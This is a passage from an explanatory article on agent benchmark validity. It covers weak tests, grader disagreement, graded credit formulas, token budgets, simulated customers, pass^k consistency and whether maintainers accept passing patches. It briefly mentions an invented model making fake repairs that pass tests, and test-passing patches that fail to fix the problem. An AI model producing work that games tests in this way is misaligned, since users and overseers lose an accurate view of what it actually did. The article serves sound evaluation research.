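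Other results do suggest that the weak tests favoured some agents. The share of passes that an agent lost ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%, which is more variation than Dong and colleagues would expect by chance. Correcting the results also left only 5 agents indistinguishable from the leader, down from 23, so the weak tests had hidden some differences near the top. The 18 agents that dropped out of this group remain nearly impossible to tell apart from one another.

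All of this assumes the strengthened tests are correct. Yu and colleagues tried to protect valid alternative solutions by having three models vote on whether a patch was equivalent to the original fix, and by loosening tests that rejected equivalent patches, but some of the remaining rejections may be mistakes. They also strengthened the tests for SWE-Bench Pro tasks about as often as those for SWE-bench Verified tasks, so a benchmark that is harder for agents doesn't necessarily have better tests.

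### Human experts and automatic graders

Changing the grader can also change which agent ranks first. Huang compares how human experts and two automatic graders judged the same 1,302 runs by four agents on AgentRewardBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate according to the experts, but GPT-4o had the highest according to a judge based on GPT-4o-mini. That judge passed 18% of the runs that the experts considered failures. The other automatic grader, a set of programmed checks, failed 42% of the runs that the experts considered successful. Each automatic grader ranked one of the six pairs of agents in the opposite order from the experts.

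The experts scored Claude only 1.1 points above GPT-4o, so a different set of tasks might also have reversed their order. The difference in overall scores between the graders is harder to dismiss. The programmed checks understated the success rate by 8.6 points and the model judge overstated it by 7.9, so switching from the checks to the judge would raise the average agent's score by 16.5 points. If a customer compared one agent's score from the checks with another's from the judge, the result would mostly reflect the difference between the graders.

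When experts have judged some of the runs that an automatic grader scored, a statistical model fitted to their judgments can correct the grader's scores. Huang's corrected averages came within 0.1 points of the experts' 27.8%. Few benchmarks provide the necessary data. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used agent benchmark set-ups and found no usable measurement of the grader's validity for any of them.

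### Credit for beating the reference

A grader can be correct and still discard useful information. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests in which better programs earn higher scores, with no fixed maximum. Dong and colleagues found that its top ten models form three tiers when ranked by contest performance. They then regraded the same runs as pass or fail, where a run passed if it matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into a single tier, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human. Giving partial credit to runs below the median did not help separate the models, because the scores that distinguished them were above it.

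Raising the pass mark solves the problem only temporarily, because each pass mark separates models in only one range of ability. When a pass required matching the contest winner, the newer models formed two tiers, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues propose giving credit on a continuous scale instead. For a measured quantity J, such as running time or contest score, the score on one task is

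s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

Here J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong reference solution. G is 1 if the result passes a basic validity check and 0 if it doesn't. A run that matches the baseline scores 0, one that matches the reference scores 1, and no run can score more than 3.

Suppose a slow database query takes 80 seconds and an expert's version takes 20. An agent whose version takes 40 seconds scores 0.5, because it halved the time once and the expert halved it twice. A 5-second version scores 2, and a 1.25-second version scores 3, the maximum. A pass mark set at the expert's time would give the last two versions the same result.

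The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on whether the designer measures time in seconds or minutes, and the credit for successive improvements should add up, so that doubling a program's speed and then tripling it earns the same total as a sixfold speedup. Logarithms are the only continuous functions that do this. They also prevent a few contests with enormous scores from dominating the average. On a linear scale, 5% of the ALE-Bench contests supplied 79% of the total, compared with 11% on the logarithmic scale. The limit of 3 prevents huge scores on tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline, since the score is divided by a tiny logarithm on those tasks.

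On ALE-Bench, this score restores the three tiers, although with only 40 contests the evidence is firm for just two. The results on other benchmarks are less favourable. The table gives the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven on SWE-fficiency. "METR tasks" are mostly software tasks collected by METR, which evaluates AI models.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
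|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 48% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 71% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | 11% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR tasks | 4% | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |

On SWE-fficiency and MLE-bench, giving credit for beating the reference produces no more tiers than pass/fail grading. In the METR data, few runs beat the reference, and the published scores are capped at that level. The extra credit helps mainly when many runs already pass. A continuous score can also separate models less well than pass/fail grading. SWE-fficiency's official score, a kind of average that failed tasks dominate, puts all seven models in one tier.

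A score with more tiers is not necessarily more valid. Graded credit separated the newer ALE-Bench models better than pass/fail did, but it did not clearly rank them better. Dong and colleagues compared each ranking with the human contest rating and found a Kendall's tau of 0.94 for the graded score and 0.91 for pass/fail, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The researchers found the same kind of hidden difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 18 of its 89 tasks, the test measures a quantity such as speed, compares it with a threshold and then discards it. They reran 13 of these tasks with four models, changing the tests only so that they printed the measurement. Pass/fail grading could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about investment portfolios, all three always passed, but Claude's typical program was 10.9 times as fast as the starting point, while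 the other two models' typical programs were 1.3 times as fast as it.

Whether that gap matters depends on what the designers want to measure. An agent that stopped once its program was fast enough may have been able to make it faster. For someone choosing a tool to speed up software, the roughly eightfold difference is more informative than the fact that the agents passed. Asthana and colleagues make a similar distinction for their consulting agents, preferring the continuous score for research and pass/fail for deciding whether an agent is ready to use.

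### Machines and token budgets

Agents run programs as they work, so the computer they use can affect their scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes Anthropic's test of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores were 6 percentage points higher under the most generous resource settings than under the tightest, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic compared six settings. Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mostly prevented crashes that were not their fault. Beyond that, the extra resources let agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

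The first effect removes noise, but the second changes what the benchmark measures, because an agent that can install large software packages doesn't need to find a method that uses fewer resources. If every system runs on the same machines and benefits equally, the ranking stays the same. The ranking could change on a leaderboard that accepts results from different companies' machines, because 6 points is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries.

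Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench sets resources by Anthropic's method and gives agents eight hours per task, so that the leading models rarely run out of time. It also corrected 19 tasks and removed 8. Such repairs can change some systems' scores more than others. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares 14 systems on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Most scored higher on 2.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points.

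The number of tokens an agent may use is another limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on its hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of those tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens per attempt.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much more models achieve with larger budgets than published evaluations normally allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The table gives the average gain for six models.

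| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

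For the two coding benchmarks, the largest published budgets already capture nearly all of the gain. Smaller budgets miss more of it. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

These experiments also allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points over counting only the first submission, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not. Most users could not give a model this feedback.

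Larger token budgets also change the gaps between models, because newer models make better use of them. AISI measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, estimated progress was about 60% faster at the larger budget.

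AISI nevertheless uses the 2.5-million-token cap for some comparisons. It explains that without the cap, the models solve too many tasks for it to calculate a horizon. The cap therefore preserves the score spread by making the test artificially hard. It still allows a fair comparison of what models can do with limited resources, but it understates how far apart they would be with a generous token budget.

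### Removing the customer

Changing the conditions of a benchmark can help show which ability it measures. For *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a set of telephone support tasks in which the agent and a simulated customer each control part of the system. For instance, the agent can turn on roaming for an account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. They also ran two variants of this default mode. In one, the agent controlled everything and had no customer to talk to. In the other, the agent still had to guide the customer but received the list of correct actions in advance.

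In the default mode, o4-mini solved 42% of tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 34%. When the models worked without a customer, o4-mini's score rose by 25 points and GPT-4.1's by 18, which widened the gap between them from 8 points to about 15. Much of the difficulty of the default tasks therefore lies in guiding the customer. Huang found that o4-mini's success rate ranges from 42.1% to 98.9% across four modes in the public results.

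The 57-point range for one model is useful evidence that the benchmark is valid, because Barres and colleagues removed one demand at a time and the scores rose, as they should if those demands cause failures. However, one model's default score should not be compared with another's score from an easier mode.

The simulated customer is a language model and makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations by hand and found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telephone ones. They attribute the lower telephone rate to the task design, which gives the customer a fixed set of tools and less freedom to improvise. Even 6% is larger than many gaps between leading systems, although errors that affect every agent equally would not favour any of them.

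### Consistency over repeated tries

Each of these benchmarks normally reports the average success rate, but two agents with the same average can behave very differently. One agent might always solve the same 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task on every try.

| Scoring rule | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one try | 60% | 60% |
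| At least one success in four tries (pass@4) | 60% | 97% |
| Success on all four tries (pass^4) | 60% | 13% |

The two agents tie on average score, but the second is far ahead on pass@4 and the first is far ahead on pass^4. All three measures summarise the same behaviour correctly. Pass@4 suits a programmer who can check four attempts and keep the best, while pass^4 suits customer service, where each caller gets one attempt and the company wants every one to succeed.

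Designers can estimate these figures without running extra groups of four. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs of a task, the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeds is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Three successes in four runs give C(3, 2) / C(4, 2), or 3/6, for pass^2. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

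Real agents fall between the two extremes. Huang found that allowing four tries raised the scores of four systems on τ²-bench by 17.7 to 20.4 points. In the original experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about the same on telephone tasks as on airline tasks, but it was less dependable on the telephone tasks, where its score fell faster as the number of required successes grew.

Requiring an agent to pass every one of several tries also magnifies faults in the benchmark. If the simulated customer ruins 6% of conversations at random, a perfect agent would score 94% on one try but 78% on pass^4, which requires four passes out of four. At the airline tasks' rate of 13%, its pass^4 score would be 57%. A consistent pass can also be wrong, as with the fake repairs made by the invented model A.

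### Whether scores predict useful work

Every method so far compares one set of benchmark results with another. A stronger test is whether the people who would use the work accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) applied this test to SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and decided whether they would add each one to the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

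Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

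The oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 30 patches that passed the tests, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 51. The number that maintainers would accept also rose a good deal. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing patches, but the share of its patches that maintainers would accept hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the improvement came from patches that now passed the tests but still had poor code quality. Near ties could also mislead. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, one more than Claude Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

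A large gap on the benchmark predicted a difference in accepted work, but smaller gaps did not reliably predict one. That conclusion rests on five models and one scaffold, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also found that acceptance improved more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but it considers this result weak. The agents could not revise their patches after criticism, as a human programmer would, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

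Acceptance does not by itself establish usefulness. METR reports that in early 2025, when the best models could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. An agent can pass many isolated tasks and still produce work that takes developers more time to check and correct than it saves.

Another approach is to give people the same tasks as the agents and see whether experts do better. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) did this for GAUGE, a benchmark in which agents build financial models to value companies. Fifty-five people each completed three tasks under the agents' conditions. Finance students averaged 43.2, junior analysts 66.0 and senior analysts 88.3. The best agent scored 53.4, below all 12 senior analysts.

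This is the known-groups test that Thurstone and Chave used for their attitude scale, and GAUGE clearly passes it. Experience in finance evidently raises the score. This doesn't show that a 5-point gap between two agents reflects a difference in financial judgement, since agents may fail for reasons that rarely affect people, such as a malformed spreadsheet. Still, few agent benchmarks have comparable evidence that their scores rise with professional skill.

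*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging benchmarks by predictive validity, defined as the correlation between how systems rank on a benchmark's own tasks and how they rank on tasks outside it. It proposes tests on held-out tasks, on different subsets and under adversarial conditions, but acknowledges that this validation has not yet been done. The choice of outside tasks would matter a great deal, because tasks scored by the same weak grader would repeat its mistakes. A more convincing study would rank several systems on a benchmark and then measure how much of their work was kept by the people who commissioned it.
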